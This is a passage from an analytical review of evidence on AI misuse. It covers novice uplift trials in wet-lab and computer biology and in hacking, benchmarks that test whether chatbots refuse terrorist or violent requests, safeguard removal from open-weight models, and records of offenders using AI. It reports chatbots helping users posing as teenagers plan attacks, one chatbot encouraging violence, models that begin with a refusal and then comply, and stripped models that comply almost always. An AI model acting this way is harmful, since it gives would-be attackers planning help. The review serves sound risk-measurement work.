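| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.1 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.3 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.5 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.4 |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was significant (80% against 63%).

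Only nine people fully succeeded, so the main result depends heavily on chance. If one more person with models had succeeded and one fewer without, U would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. The estimated uplift for a typical task of this kind was 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a test fixed in advance. The estimate suggests that a large effect was unlikely but a modest one quite possible. Even modest effects multiply over the steps of a plan. If an AI model makes each of three independent steps 1.25 times as likely to succeed,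 the whole plan becomes nearly twice as likely to succeed (1.25³ = 1.95).

Participants with models also got further before failing. At 21 of the 22 points that Hong and colleagues tracked, more participants with models than without had completed the stage, and those with models finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier. Someone who gets past an early stage is also more likely to reach the later ones, so the 21 results are not independent evidence.

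The participants' habits may have limited the benefit. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. Among participants with access to models, 40% never uploaded a picture, and those who uploaded more pictures were no better at growing cells. These results don't support the idea that models' ability to read photographs was removing a major obstacle for beginners in 2025. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that trials like this measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. People may be slow to learn to use a model well, so a trial could understate what practised users will achieve.

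### Biology on a computer

A trial of computer-based work had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of questions and tasks relevant to biological security, with up to 13 hours for the most involved problems. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% range 2.63 to 6.87).

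The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is larger than U. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to a little under 18%, a factor of about 3.6. This raised the odds from about 0.053 (0.05/0.95) to about 0.22, a factor of roughly four. The uplift is large, but novices with models still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

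Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions. Over two months, they alternated between working with and without models. Comparing each person's results in the two conditions removes differences in ability, but it can't show how much the results would vary among thousands of people. The remaining 47 participants, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each typically completed one longer task.

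Models helped on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long task in virology, where novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models didn't help there because every participant had been given the central scientific paper. If so, models helped on the other sets partly by finding the right source. But mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the virology task.

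Novices working with models scored lower than the models did alone, so they would have done better to trust the models more. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49% and novices with models 25%, so S was about 0.5. On LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%, and S was about 0.7.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, novices with models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. S was therefore about 1.3, but this is weak evidence that the novices added judgement of their own. A few participants found the exam's questions posted online in full, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers to it early. Participants could also search the web and compare several models, while the models alone answered without worked examples.

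Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result does not show that a novice with a model generally knows more than a virologist.

### Why the two trials differ

Differences between the models explain little of the gap, because both groups of novices mainly used models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance is also unlikely to explain all of it. If accuracy without models is 5%, the range that Zhang and colleagues report corresponds to a U between about 2.4 and 5.3, which barely overlaps with the range of 0.24 to 2.62 for the main laboratory result.

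The need for physical skill is a more likely explanation. In a computer task, a correct answer from the model is the finished work, and a novice can copy it. In a laboratory, the novice must carry out the advice by hand, notice when something looks wrong and describe it well enough to get useful help. Models also gave the laboratory participants incorrect details for assembling DNA, the one task on which the group with models did worse.

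The results also depend on the length of the work and how the researchers scored it. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, so help with any single question raised the score. In the laboratory, a person who completed only two of the three core tasks failed on the main measure. The laboratory results also favoured the models when scored stage by stage, though by much less than the results on the computer.

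The gap between the two results is not a reliable measure of how much the need for physical skill protects us. In their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn against directly comparing estimates of uplift from such different kinds of study. They conclude that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks, and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier. They also cite an analysis that disputes the second point and argues that laboratory trials understate the risk.

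### What forecasters had expected

Before anyone knew the laboratory results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for success at all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
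|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists were furthest away. But the virologists expected the smallest relative benefit from models, which turned out to be the better guess. They seem to have greatly overestimated beginners but not AI. There were only 17 virologists, so this could easily be luck.

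Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3% before the forecasters learned the results and 0.2% afterwards. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median rose to 0.7%. In their judgement, a fivefold uplift would roughly double the danger. They evidently thought other obstacles would still stop most people, and that some of the risk had nothing to do with novices using AI.

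The forecasters predicted that 7% would succeed with models in a repeat of the trial in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. Those predictions imply slow progress, and they had just lowered their expectations sharply after one trial with nine successes.

### Plans on paper

Amazon ran a larger trial on an unreleased model of its own. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 527 non-experts wrote attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Experts rated each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which plans had involved a model.

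Some participants wrote a plan with the model from the start, and others used only the internet. Another group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. This design separates the model's effect on creating a plan from its effect on improving one. For at least one type of weapon, the two effects moved in opposite directions.

Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that uplift would count as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the limits when the company repeated the test.

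The trial also shows that a model's capability can be a poor guide to the uplift it provides. The experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, yet only the radiological plans improved enough to count as uplift. Testing the model's answers alone would have led to similar ratings for the two dangers.

Amazon's rule makes false alarms less likely but real dangers easier to miss. A model that helped people write new plans, but not revise old ones, would pass. Gupta and colleagues also applied a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues argue against relying on such corrections in safety research, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Amazon was testing its own product, so it had a commercial interest in a standard that was hard to exceed. However, setting the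 standard beforehand made it harder for the company to explain away an unwelcome result.

Reflection AI used a different baseline when it tested its model Beam before release. In a small trial, novices who planned with Beam scored lower than those who used Kimi K3, which people could already download. Such a comparison helps a developer decide whether to publish a model by estimating how much the release would add to the existing danger. But it doesn't measure uplift over a web search. If every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each release can look harmless while the total uplift keeps growing.

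### Hacking with a model

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe a hacking trial that the AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them using AI tools, attempted three simulated attacks. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The improvement in completion rates with AI was mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and hardly anyone completed the harder attacks with or without a model.

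Novices gained most at the beginning of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues think that models gave them enough basic skill, and perhaps enough motivation, to get started. If so, models could increase the number of people who attempt an attack, even without raising the success rate among those already committed to one. Half of the participants with AI access met at least one refusal, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their ability.

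In April 2026, before publishing the trial, RAND gave the same challenges to a later generation of AI. It used Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models act on a computer, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The models solved every challenge in less than an hour each, for under $20 in total. The person running them needed no knowledge of hacking and intervened only when a process got stuck.

RAND concludes that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install the program. That is plausible, but the retest covered only the model working alone. Novices in the biology trial often did worse with a model than the model did alone, and some people would struggle with the installation. The challenges also had no defenders. Even so, when an AI agent can do the entire task, a novice no longer has to ask good questions or understand the answers, which were the main difficulties for chatbot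 users.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that covers all three conditions. The researchers recruited 40 people for a simulated security test of a company network and paired them by experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code with an open-weight model from DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours. The researchers also ran the same AI agent once by itself.

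The score depended on the number and seriousness of the weaknesses found, including many in the outer part of the network. People with the model scored 65.95 on average and people without it 26.75, so U was about 2.5. The agent alone scored 76, so S was about 0.87, which suggests that the people got in the agent's way. However, 13 of the 20 people with the model found a weakness inside the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it, and the agent found none. On this measure, both U and S are about 4.3.

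A single run is weak evidence about the agent, since an agent that could reach the internal network 30% of the time would still fail in 70% of single runs. But the records of the work suggest that people helped. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 interventions by participants, and in nearly half of them the person told the model what to do next. The model switched to a different approach after 39% of those instructions. The people seem to have supplied some of the adaptability that the agent lacked.

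The uplift also depends on whether it is calculated from the mean or the median. A few people did extremely well without a model, including the person with the highest score of all, and they raise their group's mean. The median participant scored 13 without the model and 56.5 with it, which gives a U of 4.3, compared with 2.5 using the means. The median is the better guide to what an ordinary person could do, and the mean obscures the fact that the best people may not need the help.

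The hacking results show that findings from one generation of models are weak evidence about the next. According to METR, developers launched four leading models while the laboratory trial was still running. But the hacking results don't show that a new laboratory trial would also find a large uplift, because software agents can now do nearly all the work of a simulated computer attack, while a beginner at a bench still has to do the work by hand.

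### Novices or experts?

Most of these trials recruited people with little relevant skill. Some researchers object that the help models give experts matters more. An expert knows what to ask, can spot a wrong answer, and may already have a laboratory and a plausible reason to order supplies. If models make experts dangerous before beginners, tests on beginners will reveal the danger too late.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, included trained scientists. The FBI concluded that an American government biodefence researcher posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. These cases show that experts can be malicious, but not that a model would have helped them much, since neither attack needed AI. Aum's scientists also tried to make biological weapons and failed, which may be more telling. People like them, with training,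 money and a particular gap in their knowledge, might have gained a great deal from a model.

The main reply is that there are far more novices. For any group, the expected number of extra successful attackers is

number of people × share who would attack × (success rate with model − success rate without)

Suppose a country has 100 million novices and 100,000 specialists, and one person in a million in each group would attempt mass murder. On average, 100 novices and 0.1 specialists would make an attempt. If a model raises the specialists' chance of success by 20 percentage points, it adds 0.02 successful attackers. If it raises the novices' chance by only 0.1 percentage points, it adds 0.1 successful attackers, five times as many. But if the novices' chance rises by only 0.01 percentage points, the model adds 0.01 successful attackers, half as many as it adds among the specialists.

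The dispute therefore depends partly on whether novices gain very little or nothing, and a trial with 153 people cannot detect a gain of a tenth of a percentage point. It also depends on whether novices and specialists are equally likely to attack and would do equal harm, since a specialist who succeeded might kill many more people than a novice would.

Evidence is mixed on whether novices or more experienced people gain more from AI. On the easiest attack in RAND's trial, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and that of more technical participants by 5, although these differences were not clearly distinguishable from chance. By contrast, IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in a hacking competition with 1,078 teams, experienced teams gained considerably from AI agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them.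 Because this was a competition, the teams that used AI may also have differed from the others in other ways. In OpenAI's early trial of GPT-4 on biological threats, biologists with doctorates gained more than students did, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training to gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Established experts would mainly gain speed and breadth. States might gain little relative to what they can already do, but even a small improvement could matter when they have specialists and advanced laboratories to exploit it. Insiders with authorised access to materials can also get around checks that would stop a stranger.

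Experts are worth testing even if novices are the greater danger, because experts' gains could give earlier warning. METR's article calls for pilot trials with experts to begin now, but warns that expert teams are hard to recruit and that success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure. Experts also differ so much in skill that two small groups may be unequal from the start. Testing each expert both with and without a model, on different tasks of similar difficulty, would reduce that problem.

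## Whether deployed models agree to help

Several of the earlier tests, including Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial and SecureBio's, set aside the possibility that the model may refuse, which is the first obstacle an ordinary user would meet. That makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but whether a deployed model agrees to a harmful request it can fulfil is a separate question.

A user gets useful help only if the model agrees and its answer is any good:

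chance of useful help = chance that the model agrees × chance that its answer is useful if it does

Here are two invented models:

| | Agrees | Answer is useful if it agrees | Useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Model B | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Model A would rate as three times as dangerous as model B on a capability test, although someone with an ordinary account would get useful help from B more than six times as often as from A. A test of refusals would rate A as much safer, but that rating would be wrong for anyone who could remove A's safeguards.

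Whether a model agrees to help doesn't show whether it can, since it may refuse a request it could answer, or agree and answer badly. In Mai and colleagues' fraud tests, even models without safety training usually failed to produce material that was ready to use.

A refusal rate can also overstate the share of malicious people who get no help, because people can try more than once. If a model agrees to 5% of requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one agreement (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, and the company may close the account.

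Newer models are not always less willing to help with harmful requests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked two versions of ChatGPT the same questions through accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The questions were mostly about harm to the user, such as self-harm and drunkenness. According to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), 43% of the older version's responses contained harmful content, compared with 53% for ChatGPT 5, which OpenAI had presented as safer. A refusal rate therefore applies only to the version that evaluators tested.

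### A benchmark of terrorist requests

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, announced what it calls the first AI benchmark built specifically for terrorist and violent-extremist misuse (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). The organisation had listed 152 ways terrorists might misuse AI. Its pilot covered 26 of them and graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models.

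Of these models, four were closed and 23 were open-weight, including two altered versions without safeguards. All the questions were text-only and in English. The testers asked each question separately, without following up or trying again after a refusal. They collected about 90 responses per model, or three or four for each kind of misuse, which is too few to compare two models on any one kind.

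The models refused fully in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a simple count of refusals would have made them look safer than they were. According to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), 32% of responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Roughly a quarter of the responses that were not full refusals gave no such help.

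Refusals varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about planning and secrecy. Developers seem to have trained their models mainly to recognise the most notorious requests. The weak protection against planning requests matters especially for adaptability, because a user who wants help revising a plan has to make such a request.

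Such requests are also harder to refuse sensibly, because journalists and victims of stalking have good reasons to ask how to keep their communications private, whereas few honest people need to make explosives. Every request in the benchmark was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly, and the scores don't measure how much legitimate help a model withholds.

Tech Against Terrorism had an AI agent run equivalent web searches to find what a competent person could have found in a similar time. The testers then graded how much the models' answers added to that information. They also assessed the accuracy of answers about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. On these subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the search results, and nine gave accurate content that someone could have acted on.

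Running the searches is better than relying on experts' estimates, as Mai and colleagues did. However, Tech Against Terrorism calls the difference between the two sets of information "uplift", although nobody tried to use either set.

### Could the figures be too high?

Tech Against Terrorism describes its pilot as a "deliberately conservative floor" and concludes that the real-world risk is higher. Its executive director, Adam Hadley, regards every figure as a lower bound. This is reasonable because a real user can ask a follow-up question, rephrase a request or switch languages, and each attempt gives the model another chance to help. A persistent user who asked the same models about the same subjects would probably get more help than the testers did.

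The claim is much weaker for AI models in general, because the averages depend on which models the testers chose. The two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each of the 27 models answered the same number of questions, leaving out those two would lower the share of responses that were not full refusals from 43% to about 39%. The four closed models made up only 15% of the sample. If most malicious users rely on a few well-known chatbots, the average across 27 models could be well above or below the rate for the chatbots they use.

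The overall compliance rate also depends partly on which requests the testers chose and how they presented them. For requests with identical technical content, compliance ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the presentation, and nobody knows what mix of presentations real offenders use. The 26 kinds of misuse tested were also not a random sample of the 152. Models might refuse the other 126 more or less often, so their omission from the pilot is no reason to expect a higher compliance rate.

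The web search used for comparison could have inflated the estimate of usable help. If the AI agent missed a video, a specialist forum or an old manual that a determined person would have found, the model's answer looked more valuable than it was. The agent might also have declined to collect some material if it had safeguards of its own. And if the graders checked accuracy only for the most dangerous weapons, a wrong answer on another subject could have counted as usable.

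Isolated questions also give a company little chance to notice a pattern. A company that monitors its service can close an account after several suspicious requests, even if its model would have answered the next one. The benchmark measures only the model's own refusals. Measuring the protection from monitoring would require tests over many conversations.

Even an accurate figure for usable help would not be a lower bound on harm. According to DW, Hadley accepts that a determined person will eventually find most of the information, and thinks AI mainly changes how quickly, easily and completely they can do so. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that he expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts that AI will make them more successful. The pilot can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't measure what happens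 after the model answers.

Tech Against Terrorism paid for the benchmark and offers to help developers build its list of misuses into their tests, so it has some interest in results that make such tests look necessary. This makes independent grading of the same responses more desirable, though it is no reason to reject the figures.

### Ten chatbots and a teenage user

CCDH and CNN's investigative unit tested finished products, with any filters and account rules the companies had added. They ran the tests in November and December 2025, and their report, *Killer Apps*, came out in March 2026. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

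The testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, knife attacks, political assassinations and bombings. Their messages contained clues to a violent motive. The chatbots helped in about three-quarters of responses.

Chatbots differed greatly in how often they helped. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only two chatbots refused more than half the time. SOFX, a news site, reports that Anthropic's Claude refused 68% of the time and My AI 54%.

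According to Gizmodo, the test produced 720 responses, or 72 for each chatbot. With so few responses per chatbot, chance alone could shift a rate near 50% by about 12 percentage points in either direction. My AI's 54% therefore can't be distinguished from 50%. Chance could also explain the gap between My AI and Claude, but not the gap between Claude and Perplexity. The true margins are probably wider, because the testers tried each combination twice, and two answers to the same question provide less information than answers to two different questions.

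One comparison suggests that a product's willingness to help depends on more than the model inside it. Gizmodo describes My AI as a repackaged version of ChatGPT, yet My AI refused more than half the time and ChatGPT did not. Snapchat may have added its own instructions or filters, or used a different version of the model. In either case, ChatGPT's refusal rate would have been a poor predictor of My AI's behavior.

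Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses but refused in only 68%, so in at least 8% it advised against violence without refusing to help. Character.AI was the only chatbot that actively encouraged violence, which it did in seven cases.

OpenAI called the study "flawed and misleading". The test was small, its authors campaign for stricter regulation, and it had no comparison with a web search. These weaknesses are good reasons to doubt that three-quarters is a precise measure of danger, but they explain the ranking less well, because all ten chatbots faced the same scenarios and the same standard. If the method had made harmless answers look harmful, Claude's answers should have looked worse too.

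The testers' apparent age could also have improved the companies' results. A company that protects teenagers more strictly than adults would presumably have scored worse if the testers had posed as 30-year-olds. The results are also a year old, and the companies have changed their products since then.

### What counted as help

CCDH's three-quarters and Tech Against Terrorism's third measure different things. According to Better Internet for Kids, the help CCDH found included maps and layouts of schools and political offices, comparisons of weapons, and places to buy them near a given location. Much of this is public, and under Tech Against Terrorism's rule, an answer that only repeated public information would not have counted.

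That difference explains only part of the gap. If Tech Against Terrorism had ignored web searches and counted every response that was not a full refusal, its figure would have risen to 43%, still far below three-quarters. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of products, the requests or the way the testers asked. One plausible reason is that a request for a map looks ordinary by itself, so a chatbot has no reason to refuse unless it connects the request with earlier signs of violent intent.

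The two definitions suit different purposes. If a boy has made it clear that he wants to hurt people at his school and a chatbot gives him the floor plan, the chatbot has failed to recognise a dangerous situation, even if the plan is on the school's website. CCDH's test is better at detecting that failure, while Tech Against Terrorism's is better at estimating how much the answer helped him.

By October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had tested more than 130 models, and three in five had failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) explains that a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Under the second condition, a model is more likely to fail the more questions it is asked. If a model gives such an answer 1% of the time, it has a 10% chance of failing after 10 independent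 questions and a 63% chance after 100.

A strict rule is reasonable when one answer could contribute to many deaths. But under this rule, most of the three in five models that failed could have refused nearly every request. The three-in-five figure is also a share of models, so it cannot be compared with the earlier finding that a third of responses were usable. The apparent rise is therefore no evidence that models became more willing to help between July and October.

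Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, describes another benchmark, Elevate, which does not require practical help. The Christchurch Call Foundation used it to test 11 chatbots. The foundation supports commitments that governments and technology companies made after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. In some Elevate scenarios, a user looks for information, and the chatbot should recognise when to decline or give only part of an answer. In others, the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid escalating it into an extremist view.

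In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, evaluators judge whole conversations with simulated users. *Killer Apps* and the Tech Against Terrorism pilot are poorly suited to measuring gradual escalation, since a chatbot could decline every request for practical help and still agree with a user's hatred throughout a conversation. The drawback of judging whole conversations is that people disagree about where sympathy ends and encouragement begins, so a chatbot fails a scenario when most of the judges think it did. The project also compares AI judges with human ones and treats expert judgement as the standard.

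### How far refusals can reassure

People can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so a refusal by the version that a developer publishes doesn't show that altered copies will refuse. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 after someone removed its safeguards. Altering a model in this way can damage its other abilities, but the example shows that a model's willingness to help can change almost completely without the model learning anything new. Every model altered this way in the October test failed, so the three-in-five figure also depends on how many of them the sample contained.

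In the July pilot, Tech Against Terrorism ranked Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, as the safest, and found that open models were not consistently worse than closed ones. These results are useful to a company choosing a chatbot for its customers, who will use it as supplied. They are much less useful for predicting misuse, because users can remove Falcon3's refusals, while Claude's apply to everyone who uses Anthropic's service.

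Average refusal rates are also a poor guide to what determined offenders can get, because they are limited only by the most capable model that doesn't refuse them, which may be an open-weight model that someone has altered. AISI estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking. If other skills follow this pattern, refusals by the leading closed models delay a determined and technically competent person's access to a given level of ability by about that long.

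Refusals probably protect better against people who act on impulse. Someone acting in anger is likely to ask whichever chatbot is already on their phone, and may not look for another if it refuses. For these people, the differences CCDH found between popular products matter more than what an altered model could do.

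## What malicious actors have been seen to do with AI

Even a model that would agree to any request does no harm until someone with harmful aims uses it. Adoption, the actual use of AI by malicious actors, depends more on the actors than on the model. They may not know what a model can do, or they may fear that a company will read their messages. Evidence of adoption therefore has to come from records of what people have done.

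Records lag behind events because somebody has to discover the offence, find out that AI played a part and decide to tell the public. This can take a few months for hacking and often takes longer for violence. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism points out that prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier.

The share of cases that records miss can also change. Suppose 100 offenders a year use AI, and the police notice it in 10 cases. If the police then start searching every suspect's chat history and notice it in 30, recorded use triples although actual use has stayed the same.

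Each kind of record has its own gaps. A company can monitor only its own customers, researchers on criminal forums can read only what offenders choose to write, and government agencies learn mostly about attacks that victims notice and report. All of these records may miss someone who runs an open-weight model at home and never mentions it.

### Violent attacks

In July 2026, a list of incidents kept by Tech Against Terrorism, which also built the benchmark of terrorist requests, contained more than 30 public cases in which people had used AI for operational help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

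The list does not show that AI was necessary for any of these attacks. If an attacker asked a chatbot for something trivial and then killed ten people, all ten deaths could count towards the total. Attributing a death to AI requires knowing what the attacker would have done without it. The attacker might have found the same information with a search engine, taken longer, chosen a less deadly plan or given up. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* quotes a researcher on extremism who says much of the discussion concerns this question.

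GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes three cases from 2025. AI played a role in planning an incident in Las Vegas in which someone died by suicide in an explosion. A 16-year-old who carried out a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, used AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack. A person arrested in New York for throwing a bomb onto subway tracks claimed to have used AI to help make it.

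GNET finds it difficult to determine what difference AI made in any of these cases. AI help with a manifesto may win an attacker more attention, but it doesn't make a stabbing more likely to succeed. The New York case is based on a suspect's claim, and suspects may have reasons to exaggerate or shift the blame.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a separate database that shows a notable rise in such cases that year. Plotters used freely available AI products to learn, to create images of a planned attack and to refine their tactics in conversation. Creating images is a multimodal use, and refining tactics in conversation is help that an adaptable model can give. These cases show that people with violent aims have started to use both abilities, but they don't show how much those people gained from them.

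As chatbot use grows, the number of AI-assisted plots would rise even if terrorists used chatbots only as often as everyone else. Suppose there are 50 plots a year, and the share of people who use chatbots grows from 20% to 60%. AI-assisted plots then rise from 10 to 30, while the total remains 50. To find out whether AI has made terrorism worse, researchers need to know whether the total has risen, or whether more of the plots succeed.

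### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada. OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of messages about violence. Its staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided not to because it saw no credible and imminent threat.

A company may notice a warning sign much earlier than anyone else. OpenAI had one about eight months before the attack, when there was no incident for a public list to include. The ban shows that the company found the messages alarming enough to end the user's access, but not that ChatGPT helped with the attack.

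A company sees what its users write but usually little of the rest of their lives, so it may be unable to tell a plan from a fantasy or fiction, or to find out whether a user owns a weapon. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent messages, and five of their owners will attack someone. Reporting every account would give the police all five names, along with 9,995 others. The list would be much shorter if the company reported only explicit, imminent plans, but it might include none of the five.

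With hindsight, OpenAI's threshold looks too high. Judging it fairly would also require knowing how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and what the police could have done with a report.

When a user seems dangerous, banning the account stops one product from helping them, but the company can no longer see what they do next. The person can open another account, switch to a different chatbot or carry on without AI. Unless the company tells someone who can investigate, its early warning may go unused.

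### What criminals tell each other

Most people who commit crimes online are after money, and many discuss their methods on forums. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied these discussions using a database of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collected over more than 15 years.

The researchers searched the posts for words related to AI and kept the discussions that had started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. This left 97,895 discussions, which they used software to sort by topic. Two researchers then examined about 3,200 of them closely, and one of the two read more than 20,000 others.

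Hughes and colleagues compared their findings with two imagined futures. In the more extreme one, packaged AI agents allow one person to do the work of a criminal gang. In the milder one, chatbots that write code bring in more beginners and make experienced criminals somewhat more productive, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. The discussions were closer to the milder future, except that AI had not noticeably lowered the skill barrier for beginners.

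Beginners had little use for AI-written code because they could already get ready-made scripts that worked. They also valued the company and status they found on the forums, which a chatbot teaching hacking could not provide. Skilled offenders gained more, but mostly used AI for routine programming, where it replaced cheat sheets and code copied from elsewhere.

Many people advertised or asked for "dark AI", meaning chatbots supposedly made for crime, but rarely discussed whether it was useful. Offenders mostly used ordinary commercial products. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging evidence that safeguards on those products limited the harm.

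AI had made the most difference in activities that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and some romance scams. Good predictions of average behaviour could help in these activities, but the study does not show that offenders were using AI to make them. Discussions of voice cloning on the forums remained few and steady during those three years, even though synthetic voices improved.

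The AI-related topics that the software identified never drew more than 100 new discussions a month. That figure is probably too low, because when Hughes and colleagues checked the software on six forum boards devoted to AI, it had failed to assign 43.7% of the discussions to any topic.

The researchers' search method also affected what they found. They used a language model to pick out discussions of AI-assisted programming, and about four-fifths of its choices were relevant. But those discussions were misleading as a picture of AI use overall, because they left out other uses that were much more common. A researcher who looks only for the most feared use may find plenty of examples and overlook what most offenders are doing.

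Forums are also an imperfect guide to behaviour, because people who have found a profitable use for AI have reason to keep quiet about it and those selling AI tools have reason to exaggerate. The study, by design, excludes states and serious organised crime, which have more money and expertise than the typical forum member.

### Hacking from February to November 2026

Google can observe some of these more capable groups more closely because they use its Gemini model and its security staff investigate attacks. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that in the last three months of 2025, groups backed by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were using language models to do technical research, choose targets and write deceptive messages. They worked faster as a result, but Google had seen no breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat.

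One group used Gemini to look for email addresses and account details, and Google soon saw the group target all of those accounts. Few outsiders could have connected the use of a model to a later attack. But the connection doesn't show how much Gemini contributed, since the group might have found the same addresses with a search engine.

Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use. For the first time, it had found an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, and Google may have stopped them by discovering it first. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid login.

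Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had the textbook style of a language model and included an invented severity score. It had not seen a model being used, and did not think that the criminals had used Gemini. The style and the invented score are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google argues, however, that models are particularly good at finding flaws of this type.

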